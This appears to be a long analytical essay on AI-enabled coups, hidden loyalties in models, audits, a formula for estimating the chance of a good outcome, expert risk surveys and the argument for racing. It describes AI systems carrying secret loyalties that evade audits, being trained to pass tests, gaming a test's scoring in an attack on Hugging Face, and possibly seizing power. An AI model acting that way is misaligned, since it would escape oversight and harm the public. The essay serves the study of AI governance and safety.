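*Mythos and AI enabled coups* argues that Anthropic's Mythos model, which the company withheld from the public in spring 2026, already makes some of these plans more plausible because a smaller group could use it to cause targeted disruption. But disrupting a country is much easier than governing it, and the model could not have replaced the people a new ruler would need.

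The routes also reinforce one another. An executive with exclusive access to the best AI could use it to hide loyalties that nobody else had the skill to find, and a president could ask it how to get loyal robots past the legislature.

#### How likely it is

Davidson sees large obstacles to such a plot, especially for a company. An army would use hundreds of specialised AI systems, and a plotter would need hidden control over enough of them to win. Military engineers already look for foreign sabotage and might find the tampering. The plotter would also have to trust the AI, because if it were secretly misaligned, he might seize power and then lose it to the AI.

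Asked on AXRP how likely an AI-enabled coup was in the United States, Davidson said 10% but called the number "very made up". He reasoned that a coup might need two uncertain steps, each about 40% likely, which gives 16%. He wondered whether his estimate should be higher, since either a company or the government could attempt a coup. The figure is best read as one specialist's view that a coup is unlikely but not remote.

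### Remedies and their weaknesses

Forethought recommends rules against using AI for coups, technical measures to enforce them, and enough power held by others to stop anyone who breaks the rules. Its main proposals correspond to the three routes.

| Danger | Main remedies | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| AI workers loyal to one leader | Train AI to obey the law, and divide command of military AI among several people | The law may be unclear in a crisis, when a leader is most likely to claim special powers |
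| Hidden loyalties | Audit models, have several people check every change, and buy military AI from several developers | Auditors may lack the access or skill to find a loyalty that a leading developer has hidden |
| Exclusive access | Disclose what the best models can do, and share them with auditors, legislators and other outsiders | Wider access to hacking or weapons skills could help terrorists and hostile states |

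An audit's value depends on what the auditors can see. Policy Gradients' *Conflict of Interest* describes a test in which researchers planted a hidden goal in a model and asked several teams to find it. The teams that could examine the model's weights and training data found the goal, but the team that could only question the model did not. Most outside auditors can only question the model.

It may be easier to prevent hidden loyalties than to find them. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* recommends making sure nobody can secretly change a model's weights, its training data or the computers that train it. Forethought suggests storing a digital fingerprint of each finished model in several places, because any later change to the weights would change the fingerprint. A fingerprint can't reveal a loyalty that someone planted during training, so several people would still have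 to check the training itself. Davidson would also keep the team that shapes a model's character away from the code that tests it, since a plotter who knew the tests could train the model to pass them.

Davidson and his co-authors admit that a leader who wants power could try to remove all these safeguards, but they give three reasons to think the safeguards would still help. A government can't change its contract with a developer on its own. Other powerful people would resist losing information or authority. Many leaders may be opportunists who would take power if it were easy but wouldn't dismantle a whole system of checks to get it. The last reason seems the most persuasive, although it gives little reassurance about the few leaders who are determined.

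Race pressure also weakens the remedies, because logging every use of a model and having several people approve each change take time. Forethought therefore wants researchers to make these precautions less burdensome now, before anyone has a strong reason to remove them.

Some remedies could make a loss of control more likely. An AI soldier that refuses illegal orders helps protect against a tyrant, but it must judge for itself which orders are illegal, and its judgement might be wrong or its aims misaligned. Forethought suggests a remote off-switch that works even if the AI's training has failed. Whoever held the switch would have considerable power, so control of it would have to be divided in the same way as control of the weapons.

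A similar conflict arises over whether a country should combine its AI companies into one national project. This would end the race between them and might improve security, but it would leave no independent developer able to check the project's AI for hidden loyalties. Davidson thinks a very well-designed project could be safer than the present arrangement, because so little restrains the companies now, but he would prefer several companies under strict regulation.

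### Who might seize power

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei ranked the possible culprits. He put the Chinese Communist Party first, followed by democracies that are competitive in AI, other autocracies, and AI companies. The order reflects both how capable each group is and how it already behaves. He wrote that China is second only to the United States in AI and already runs a high-tech surveillance state.

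Amodei worries that democratic governments could use AI to escape the checks on them. He would forbid them to use it for mass surveillance or mass propaganda against their own citizens, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*. He finds autonomous weapons harder to judge because democracies may need them for defence, but he fears that too few people would have their "fingers on the button". Anthropic sells to the American government and had a defence contract worth up to $200 million at the time. The Decoder concluded that these sales didn't fundamentally contradict his limits, but that Anthropic's products could still strengthen autocracy at home.

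The head of an AI company, quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), admitted that it was "somewhat awkward" for him to name AI companies as a risk. These companies control the data centres and know best how to use the models, and some are in daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of people, whom they could try to brainwash. He said how they are governed deserves a lot of scrutiny.

thezvi found it curious that companies came only fourth. Amodei has an obvious interest in ranking other people's organisations above his own, although he could have left companies out altogether. There is also a fair argument for his order, because a company has no army, police force or courts and would have to get past a government that has all of them. But a company gets the newest AI before any government does. Its position in the ranking should therefore rise as the gap grows between the models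 it uses privately and those it shares, and Anthropic widened that gap in November when it stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public.

### Who reaches the top

Competition makes people with certain traits more likely to end up in charge of advanced AI, and a desire for power may be one of those traits.

An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose there are 2,000 candidates for control of the winning AI, and 5% of them, or 100 people, would seize power if they could. Each of these power-seekers has a 4% chance of reaching the small group in charge, while each of the other 1,900 candidates has a 1% chance. On average, the group will contain four power-seekers and 19 other people. Power-seekers will then make up 4 out of 23 members, or about 17%, more than three times their share of the candidates.

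The advantage can build up over several steps. If power-seekers are 1.6 times as likely as others to succeed at each of three steps (founding a company, keeping control of it and winning the race), they are about four times as likely to succeed at all three. Selection can also work against power-seekers. If colleagues and boards spot them and make them half as likely as others to reach the top, the 5% falls to about 2.6%.

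In *Reducing Long-Term Risks from Malevolent Actors* (2020), David Althaus and Tobias Baumann give reasons to expect that malevolent people are more likely than others to gain power. By malevolent people, they mean those with strong traits of narcissism, psychopathy, Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others) and sadism. Such people may want power more than others do and have fewer scruples about how they get it. They point to Hitler, Stalin and Mao as leaders who seem to have had these traits and who caused enormous harm. These cases show how much damage one such person can do, but not how common such people are among leaders, since the three are famous for being among the worst.

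Broader evidence suggests a weaker effect. *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?* (Landay, Harms and Credé, 2019) combined many studies and found a correlation of only about 0.07 between psychopathic traits and becoming a leader. If both follow a bell curve, a person with very strong psychopathic traits (two standard deviations above average) is about 1.4 times as likely as an average person to be in the top 1% for leadership, and about twice as likely to be in the top one in a million. An advantage of two would raise the 5% in the example to just under 10%, not 17%. But most of those studies were of ordinary workplaces, and a person can want to rule the world without being a psychopath, for example because they sincerely believe everyone else would rule it worse.

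Althaus and Baumann would like researchers to develop tests for malevolence that people can't fake. A reliable test could help a board choose a chief executive, but rivals would also have a strong incentive to misuse it against each other. It also wouldn't identify decent people whom power later changes, as Sutskever and Brockman worried in 2017 that it would change Musk. Limits on any leader's power protect against both malevolent people and those whom power changes.

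### Whether a human takeover would be worse than an AI takeover

Davidson (2025) questions the common assumption that any human ruler would be better than a misaligned AI in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, which he calls a rough research note.

Davidson first compares an average AI with an average person. Evolution often rewarded people for being selfish when they could get away with it, and ordinary life still does. But developers can watch a model closely during training and reward it for being honest and kind. He thought the models of early 2025 lived up to human moral standards better than most humans do, and he expected this to remain true on average.

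But neither an average AI nor an average person would take over the world, so the fair comparison is between an AI that has seized power and a human who has. Restricting the comparison in this way, which statisticians call conditioning, can reverse the answer. In an invented example, 90 of 100 possible AIs have good values. One of those 90 would seize power, as would nine of the ten with bad values, so only one in ten of the AIs that take over has good values. Of 100 people, 70 have good values. One of those 70 would seize power, as would four of the other 30, so one in five of the people who take over has good values. In this example, good values are more common among AIs than among people, but less common among the AIs that take over than among the people who do.

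Davidson accepts that conditioning makes an AI takeover look much worse, because it suggests that alignment has failed, but he thinks it may have failed only partly. Developers try both to give an AI good values and to make it accept correction, and they could succeed at the first but fail at the second. If six of the 90 AIs with good values would seize power, rather than one, then six of the 15 AIs that take over have good values, which is 40%, compared with 20% for the humans.

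Davidson expects a person who seizes the world to be worse than most people, self-obsessed and perhaps vengeful or sadistic, whereas an AI with strange aims would have no reason to be cruel for the sake of cruelty. He also thinks a very capable AI would avoid some disastrous mistakes, although a human ruler could ask an AI for advice. On the other hand, a human ruler who already had everything might have less reason to mistreat people. Davidson leans towards thinking an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one.

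The replies mostly criticise Davidson's optimism about AI. In the forum discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, one commenter notes that models often learn a different goal from the one their trainers intended. In a well-known example, a system meant to recognise tumours learned to recognise measuring rulers instead. People could work out what had gone wrong, but the aims of a more complex AI might be harder to understand or have nothing to do with human welfare. Davidson himself raises the related problem that future models will spend much more of their training completing tasks and much less learning to be kind. The attack on Hugging Face by agents preoccupied with their test's scoring fits this concern.

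The same commenter argues that an AI takeover is much more likely than a human one to end in human extinction, because almost no competent person wants everyone dead. Under a human tyrant, the commenter says, people would survive and things might eventually improve. Another commenter answers that past tyrants spared people partly because they needed them, and that a Hitler who could replace anyone with a machine might have killed more than 95% of humanity. The first commenter replies that people mostly want things from other people, even if only their fear, and that machines might not satisfy them.

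The best argument for preferring a human takeover to an AI takeover is that things could improve later, but AI weakens this argument. Tyrannies have often ended when the tyrant died or lost the army's support, but Forethought warns that a ruler could use AI to preserve his aims long after his death. Whether a human takeover would be worse therefore depends on how likely the AI is to kill everyone and how permanent the human's rule would be, and nobody has good evidence on either. Keeping a human in control is not a sufficient goal, because it matters a great deal which human it is and who can remove them.

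### What counts as evidence of good intentions

Developers say they want to benefit humanity, but a developer that planned to rule humanity would say the same. So a statement or promise is useful evidence of good intentions only if a developer with bad intentions would be less likely to make or keep it.

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a developer is sincere. If the developer keeps a promise that requires little sacrifice, as 95% of sincere developers and 90% of insincere ones would, the observer should raise that estimate only to 51%. If it keeps a promise that requires a large sacrifice, as 80% of sincere developers but only 20% of insincere ones would, the estimate should rise to 80%. These invented figures illustrate why actions that require sacrifice deserve more attention than mission statements.

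#### Charters and voting control

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power", and to stop competing and start helping if a careful project with similar values came close to building AGI first. These are the right kinds of promise, because OpenAI would have to give up a great deal to keep them. But OpenAI decides whether another project is careful enough to deserve its help, so an outsider would find it hard to prove that it had broken the second promise.

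Voting rights are easier to verify. Mark Zuckerberg held about 61% of the votes at Meta in 2025, and Google's two founders together held a majority of the votes at its parent company, Alphabet. The founders' intentions matter more at such companies, since other shareholders can't outvote them. After OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, its nonprofit foundation owned about a quarter of the company but kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors.

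In 2023, Anthropic set up a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company and gave it the right to eventually choose most of the board. A large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without its consent. Public investors have only been able to buy Anthropic's shares since November 2026, so they have not yet put much pressure on the trust's independence.

All these arrangements determine who can dismiss the chief executive. They don't stop an executive from misusing AI in secret, and Davidson sees few effective checks against that at any company. Even the right to dismiss an executive may not be enough, since OpenAI's directors fired Sam Altman in 2023 and he returned within days.

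#### Kept and broken promises

Amodei says Anthropic delayed the first version of Claude by about six months, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT, partly because it didn't want to start a race. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series Dario Amodei Anthropic*, he suggested that the company gave up a chance at the success ChatGPT had. If so, its restraint was expensive. But this is his own account, and Anthropic was also unsure whether Claude was safe, which would give any business a reason to wait.

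AI companies did not stick to other commitments when they became inconvenient. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to research how to control superintelligence and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Fortune reported in 2024, citing people familiar with the work, that the team never received that computing power. OpenAI disbanded the team within a year of announcing it. Google said in 2018 that it would not build AI for weapons, and dropped the pledge in 2025. In 2026 Anthropic loosened its promise to delay dangerous models.

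A broken promise doesn't prove that the developer meant harm, because circumstances change and some promises were unwise. But a winner would face more pressure to break its word than any of these companies has faced so far.

#### Published rules for models

Rules for a model's behaviour are more useful than a general mission because outsiders can test whether the model follows them. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, tells the model to refuse to help anyone seize illegitimate power, even if Anthropic asks. This is one of the rules Forethought recommends. Amodei thought it feasible to train Claude during 2026 so that it almost never violated the spirit of the constitution.

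Such rules protect people only if nobody can secretly change them. Davidson told AXRP that Musk was altering the instructions of his company's model, Grok, to make it promote political views he liked. Users can notice a change like that by asking the model questions. But a person planning a power grab would have good reason to use a model that the public never sees. Anthropic's constitution applies to its general-purpose models but not to every specialised one.

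## Estimating the chance of a good outcome

Three numbers for each contender are enough to estimate the chance of a good outcome. The first, *w*, is the contender's chance of winning the race. The second, *c*, is its chance of keeping control of its AI if it wins. The third, *g*, is its chance of using the AI well if it wins and keeps control.

Multiplying the three gives the chance that this contender wins and the result is good. Adding up the products gives the total:

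chance of a good outcome = sum of *w* × *c* × *g* over all contenders

### A worked example

Suppose there are three contenders. A is ahead and fairly careful, B is somewhat behind, and C is unlikely to win but would probably misuse the AI if it did. All the figures are invented.

| Contender | *w* | *c* | *g* | Wins, good outcome | Wins, loses control | Wins, bad or mixed use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
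| A | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 28% | 15% | 7% |
| B | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 14.4% | 12% | 3.6% |
| C | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 4% | 10% | 6% |
| Total | 1 | | | 46% | 37% | 17% |

A or B wins 80% of the time, and each would use a working AI well four times out of five. The chance of a good outcome is still below half, mostly because any of the three could lose control of its AI. C wins only 20% of the time but accounts for more than a third of the bad or mixed use.

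The chance of a good outcome rises to 54% if C's whole chance of winning goes to A. It also rises to 54% if C stays in the race but every contender's chance of keeping control increases by ten percentage points.

The two changes affect the bad outcomes differently, however. Moving C's chance to A lowers loss of control from 37% to 33% and bad or mixed use from 17% to 13%. Better control lowers loss of control much further, to 27%, but raises bad or mixed use to 19%, because a winner with bad intentions also keeps control more often.

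### No winner, and outcomes in between

The three chances of winning add up to 1, so the example assumes that somebody wins. If the race might end without a winner, the formula must also add the chance of no winner multiplied by the chance of a good outcome in that case. With a 25% chance of no winner and a 60% chance that things then go well (both invented), the total is 0.75 × 46.4% + 0.25 × 60%, or about 50%. The 60% would be hard to estimate in practice because "no winner" covers both a stall in progress and a world with several very powerful developers, and the second could be much more dangerous.

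The formula also treats every outcome as either good or not good, so a mediocre future under a well-meaning winner counts the same as a tyranny. One fix is to score each outcome from 0 to 1. If half of the 17% consists of mediocre futures and each scores 0.5, the total rises from 46% to about 51%. That total is an average score, though, not a probability. People who disagree about how bad a mediocre future is will get different totals from the same forecast.

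Loss of control may also be a matter of degree. Katja Grace, who leads a series of surveys of AI researchers, points out in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) that people's values differ even after long reflection. If an AI's aims fell within the human range, the future it made should be no worse, on average, than one chosen by another person. Developers would then only have to get its aims close enough, though Grace says nobody knows how close that is. If one loss of control in ten turned out well, the example's total would rise by nearly four points.

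Grace is hopeful because AI trained on examples tends to learn them well. An AI trained on many photographs of faces doesn't leave out the nose when it generates a face. The comparison is weaker for models that spend more of their training completing tasks, as Davidson expects future models to.

### Why the factors move together

The way C's chance of winning passes to A matters because it can change other numbers in the table. If C gives up, A and B have one fewer rival and may take more care, as developers do in Gan's scenario. If A gets ahead by skipping tests, and B skips some to keep up, both are less likely to keep control. Suppose A's *c* falls from 0.7 to 0.6 and B's from 0.6 to 0.5. The chance of a good outcome is then 46% again, so the gain disappears. To judge the argument for racing, we need to know how much control a better-intentioned leader can give up before the chance of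 a good outcome is no higher than it was.

People inside the companies report this kind of pressure. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that every company and country faces intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for a joint slowdown. They are well placed to notice that *c* falls as a race tightens, but their statement can't show how far it falls.

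The third factor, *g*, depends on who is in charge by the time the AI works. A company's founders might use it well while a government that took over the company might not, or the reverse. A forecaster who thinks a government takeover is likely should enter the company twice, once under its present management and once under the government, with a separate *c* and *g* for each.

Outsiders' uncertainty about a contender also makes its factors correlated. Suppose they think a developer is equally likely to be careful, with a *c* of 0.8 and a *g* of 0.9, or reckless, with a *c* of 0.4 and a *g* of 0.3. Both factors average 0.6, and multiplying the averages gives a 36% chance of a good outcome if this developer wins. But the careful version has a 72% chance and the reckless one 12%, which average 42%. Multiplying the averages gives too low an answer because the more competent version also has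 better intentions.

Winning is evidence about which version the developer is. If the reckless version is three times as likely to win, a developer that wins is probably reckless, and the chance of a good outcome given that it wins falls to 27%. (These figures are also invented.) The same kind of selection can bring power-seekers to the top of a company. The right *g* is therefore the one for the people who would be in charge after a victory, who may be worse than the contender's staff as a whole.

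### What surveys have asked

The best-known surveys on advanced AI come from the research group AI Impacts. In October 2023 it surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), by Grace of AI Impacts, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes these results and those of a smaller survey from 2022.

For one question, researchers were to assume that unaided machines would eventually do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100% probability among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" (such as rapid growth in human flourishing) to "extremely bad" (such as human extinction). In 2023 the median was 10% for extremely good and 5% for extremely bad. About 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones.

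This question comes closest to the total the formula calculates, because it covers good, bad and partly good outcomes. However, it doesn't separate accidents from tyranny or specify who built the machines.

AI Impacts asked smaller groups more direct questions. It asked 1,321 researchers for the probability that AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%. It asked another 661 about the same outcome caused specifically by "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", and the median was 10%.

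The survey's second question comes closest to *c*, but loss of control is a broader event than extinction or permanent disempowerment. The 37% chance of losing control in the worked example is consistent with the survey's 10% only if nearly three in four losses of control lead to neither outcome.

The two medians are also inconsistent with each other, since a disaster with one particular cause can't be more likely than the same disaster with any AI-related cause. This is partly because different people answered the two questions and they tended to choose round numbers. In the first group, 47% gave an answer of at least 10%, compared with 51% in the second, and that small difference was enough to move the median from 5% to 10%.

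AI Impacts ran its next survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), it invited 19,874 researchers, about 10% responded, and 1,580 answers went into the analysis. The median answer to the broad question about extinction or disempowerment doubled to 10%, and the mean was 18.3%. Across all three versions of the question, 51% of researchers put the chance at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more.

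Researchers at frontier companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less in the venues AI Impacts sampled. The answers also predate the attack on Hugging Face and every AI model released in 2025 and 2026. They are evidence of what academic researchers believed two years earlier, and opinion may have changed a lot since.

#### The missing question about use

None of these surveys included a question about how the winner of the race would use its AI. The closest evidence on *g* is about fear of misuse. In 2023, 73% of the researchers who rated a list of dangers thought that authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations deserved substantial or extreme concern. As Grace and colleagues note, people may call a danger concerning because it is likely or because it would be terrible, and we can't tell which from their answers.

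*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports probabilities from 272 experts, who rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. They judged that the centralisation of power had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, even if governments and companies took practical steps to prevent it. But a financial loss of more than $100 billion counted as a catastrophe, and a loss that size could leave every government in place. The experts also did not assume that anyone had won the race.

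In October 2026 the publication Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers online. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that most saw the main risks in how people would use AI and in its effects on society, and that 48.5% expected a good long-run effect on humanity. The 48.5% is the share of respondents who were optimistic, whereas the 46% in the worked example is a probability, so the poll does not support that estimate. Everyone in a group could expect a good outcome while believing there was a 40% chance of a bad one.

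Forecasts of *w* have a similar gap. Prediction markets such as Polymarket take bets on which company's model will top a public ranking on a given date. Bettors are predicting who will lead by a few points for a few weeks, not who will win the race.

### What individual researchers estimate

After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, several well-known researchers gave their own estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI. According to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate". The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reported that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance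 of extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high".

Others gave much higher estimates. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists an estimate of about 50% from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who gave no time limit in the statement it cites. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years, but only if there was no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Their time frames and assumptions differ, so the gap between their estimates may overstate or understate how much they disagree.

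These are estimates of extinction risk, so they combine *w* and *c* with the chance that an out-of-control AI would kill everyone. They also come from people reporters quoted during a wave of alarm, and a researcher who put the risk at 0.1% was less likely to make the news.

The statement that best matches *c* contains no number. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, said he now saw "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. One reader might take "meaningful" to mean 2% and another 30%.

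For human power grabs, the main individual estimate is Davidson's "very made up" 10% for an AI-enabled coup in the United States. Converting it into a *g* requires dividing by the chance that the winner keeps control of its AI, because a plotter who loses control can't use the AI to rule. In the worked example, that chance is 63%. If the 10% applied to that winner, about 16% of winners still in control would carry out a coup (10 ÷ 63), so the average *g* could be no higher than 84%, even before counting other misuse. The conversion is rough because Davidson was considering one country and did not assume a single winner.

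### Whether the numbers mean anything

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think governments should not base policy on figures like these. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability by pointing to similar past cases, by deducing it from a well-tested theory, or by judgement. An insurer can count past car crashes, and an astronomer can use physics to calculate an asteroid's path. Extinction by AI has no past cases and no agreed theory, so forecasters can rely only on judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor describe the resulting estimates as speculation "laundered through pseudo-quantification".

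A forecaster's good record on other questions is weak evidence that their estimate of the chance of extinction is accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared a year's predictions with what happened, but no one would be left to score a correct forecast of extinction. Common scoring methods also barely penalise mistakes about rare events. One of them, the Brier score, squares the gap between a forecast and the outcome. If the true chance of an event is 0.1% and a forecaster says 1%, the mistake adds an average penalty of 0.00008. Saying 60% when the true chance is 50% adds an average of 0.01, more than a hundred times as much. A forecaster could therefore overstate the chance of every rare disaster tenfold and still rank among the best.

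#### Who answers, and what they hear

Estimates can vary greatly depending on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that a Harvard audience, who had chosen to attend an event about the danger from AI, gave a median answer between 40% and 60%. AI researchers had given a median of 5% on almost the same question. In 2022, a group of 88 superforecasters, generalists with excellent records on other questions, gave a median of 0.38% for human extinction from AI by 2100, compared with 3% for AI experts. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reported on a 2026 poll of 50 Nordic researchers and experts by the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet. Three mathematicians at one Swedish university put the risk of extinction or a comparable loss of control by 2050 at 60% to 80%, others thought it low, and a third group said too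 little was known to estimate it.

The wording of survey questions also affects forecasts. In AI Impacts' latest survey, researchers expected an even chance that machines would do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2042. For automating every *occupation*, the date was 2098. The two events are nearly the same, and AI Impacts can't fully explain the 56-year gap. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, lists such framing effects among the well-documented weaknesses of expert surveys, along with the risk of oversampling people who are optimistic about what AI can do.

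Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argues that AI Impacts inflates the danger by asking about extinction at all. The 2023 survey allows a check on this, though only a partial one, because its general question also mentioned extinction as an example. When researchers answered that question by dividing 100% among good and bad effects, 38% gave at least 10% to the worst category. When they were asked directly about extinction or disempowerment, between 41% and 51% gave it at least 10%. Direct wording therefore seems to raise the numbers somewhat, but most of the concern remains without it. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, Grace says that misunderstandings have led people to underestimate how robust the survey is.

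#### Why so many people say 10%

Agreement on a number is reassuring only if people reached it independently. The median in the latest AI Impacts survey was 10%, and Hinton, Nanda and Anthropic's Evan Hubinger all gave 10% or "more than 10%" for extinction. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers the survey's broad question. Their median was also 10%, and nine in ten answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower range than the experts gave. The paper warns that the models were probably repeating their training data, including published polls of experts.

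Researchers also read those polls, and for many people 10% may have become a conventional way of saying that a disaster is unlikely but still much too likely to accept. Hinton said in the same interview that "nobody knows how to estimate it".

#### Why decisions still need an estimate

A government that does nothing about a risk is also judging how large it is. In *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, Molly Hickman of the forecasting site Metaculus replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that people who give probabilities can be held accountable, because others can track who predicts AI progress well. She thinks probabilities can usefully complement scenarios and forecasts in words. Her point about accountability works best for questions that will be settled soon, and those can at least help to identify who understands AI.

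Policymakers are already weighing the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe against the benefits of global AI leadership, which requires some idea of how large the risk is. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports that a majority of the national-security professionals it surveyed thought the risk was at or above the level they would tolerate to pursue that leadership. The survey covered only 111 people, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, supported the work.

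The estimate may not have to be precise. Suppose a safety rule would reduce AI's benefits by 2% but also cut by a fifth the chance of a disaster that destroyed all of them. On these invented figures, the rule is worth having if the chance of disaster is above about 9%. Hinton and Irving could both support it, although one's estimate is five times the other's. But the experts' uncertainty still matters for this rule, because the survey's 2023 median of 5% is too low to justify it and the later median of 10% is high enough.

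Narayanan and Kapoor look for policies that do some good across the whole range of risk estimates, even if the risk turns out to be negligible. That is sensible when such policies exist, and better security at AI companies is probably one. But this approach gives little guidance on measures with large downsides, such as a long pause, which are worthwhile only if the risk is large.

The formula can also help compare policies when nobody trusts its total. If every contender in the worked example were only half as likely to keep control, moving C's chance of winning to A would add less than four percentage points to the chance of a good outcome, down from seven in the original example. Raising every contender's chance of keeping control by ten percentage points would still add seven. A person who is pessimistic about control should therefore care more about improving it than about who wins,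 even if the original total of 46% is wrong, though the comparison also depends on how hard each change would be to achieve.

#### Combining estimates

People who accept such probabilities still disagree about how to average them. Suppose someone thinks two theories are equally likely, one implying a 0.1% chance of disaster and the other 50%. The ordinary average of the two chances is about 25%, but the geometric mean, the square root of their product, is 2.2%.

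Alex Bates argues in *'Dissolving' AI Risk* that ordinary averages mislead when a forecast multiplies several uncertain steps, because a few very high estimates dominate the result. His best estimate of the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI was 1.6%, and he thought the true risk was more likely than not below 3%. A critic in the forum discussion said Bates had greatly exaggerated the case for using the geometric mean instead, and Bates accepted that there was a reasonable argument for the ordinary average.

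The ordinary average is the right one for a single person deciding what to do. If there is an even chance that the 50% theory is true, the chance of disaster is about a quarter, however harmless the other theory is. Bates's approach is more useful for describing the situation, because it shows that the average risk can be frightening even when there is a good chance that the danger is small. This makes research into which theory is true especially valuable.

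#### Amodei's dice

Amodei objects to treating the risk as fixed. Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* reported that he thinks an extra year or two of alignment work could reduce it substantially.

Amodei is saying that *c* in the formula is partly a choice. His objection applies to anyone who quotes a single number without saying what policy it assumes. Williams's 70% avoids this problem because he said what would have to be absent for it to hold. A forecaster could also give two estimates, one for a race at full speed and one for a coordinated slowdown. The difference would show how much the slowdown would raise the chance of a good outcome.

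But most people have no say in how carefully Anthropic or OpenAI trains a model, so for them a forecast has to include the chance that the developers will choose wrongly. Amodei's confidence that good choices would keep the risks very small is also an estimate of *c*, and he has published neither a number nor a calculation that others could check.

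## The argument for racing so that the better side wins

Someone who accepts every warning about races may still decide to join one, because the alternative seems to be leaving the prize to somebody worse. In terms of the formula, such a person wants to raise *w* for the contender with the highest *g*, and expects this to matter more than any fall in *c*. The full argument has five premises:

1. Somebody will build advanced AI, whatever our side does.
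2. Whoever builds it first will gain lasting power.
3. Our side would use that power better than the other side would.
4. Racing makes our side more likely to be first.
5. The added danger from racing costs less than our side gains from its better chance of winning.

The argument needs all of its premises. If the first is false, our side could avoid the danger by not building the AI, and if the second is false, losing the race is bearable. Mateusz divides the American version similarly and notes that people usually debate only whether to race, leaving the rest as background assumptions. One of these is what he calls the "beneficial US hegemony thesis", the American form of the third premise.

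### Companies and states

When applied to companies, the argument is that a careful laboratory should lead. Amodei writes that refusing to build AI would either deprive humanity of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers, and that building it too fast would be reckless. He proposes a middle way, the "race to the top", in which Anthropic's success would push its rivals to be careful too. In this form, the third premise is as much about competence as about intentions.

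However, a careful company also adds competition, which could make its rivals hurry and outweigh any safety they gain from its example. As a made-up example, suppose two careless developers each have a 50% chance of controlling their AI if they win. A careful developer with a 70% chance then joins the race, and all three are equally likely to win. If nothing else changes, the chance that the winner keeps control rises from 50% to about 57%. But if the extra competition lowers every developer's chance by more than seven percentage points, the winner is less likely to keep control than before the careful developer joined. In Gan's scenario, adding a third developer raises the chance of catastrophe by 22 percentage points, although Gan's developers are all equally careful and none sets an example for the others.

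The argument is stronger for a company that is already near the front. If Anthropic closed, many of its staff and chips would probably go to its competitors, so the race would continue at nearly the same speed with one fewer careful developer.

Between states, the argument is that democracies should build advanced AI before autocracies do. Jack Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that AI systems reflect the societies that build them. He said AI built in authoritarian nations would be "inescapably intertwined and imbued with authoritarianism", whatever its builders personally wanted. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, adds that powerful AI may free autocrats from needing human enforcers.

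### A break-even test

The fifth premise compares a gain with a cost, so it is possible to calculate how much control a side can afford to lose. Suppose our side would use a working AI well 80% of the time, and the rival 40%. If both sides pace themselves, each has a 50% chance of winning, and whoever wins has a 70% chance of keeping control. The chance of a good outcome is

0.7 × (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 42%

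If our side races, its chance of winning rises to 80%, and the chance of a good outcome becomes

*c* × (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4) = *c* × 0.72

where *c* is the winner's chance of keeping control after a race. Racing pays only if *c* × 0.72 is more than 42%, which means that *c* must stay above about 58%. Our side can therefore give up nearly 12 percentage points of control, but no more.

All these numbers are invented, and the threshold moves when they change.

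| Change to the example | Racing pays if control stays above |
|---|---|
| None | 58% |
| The rival would use AI well 60% of the time | 64% |
| The rival would use AI as well as our side would | 70% |
| The rival would never use AI well | 44% |
| Racing raises our chance of winning only to 65% | 64% |
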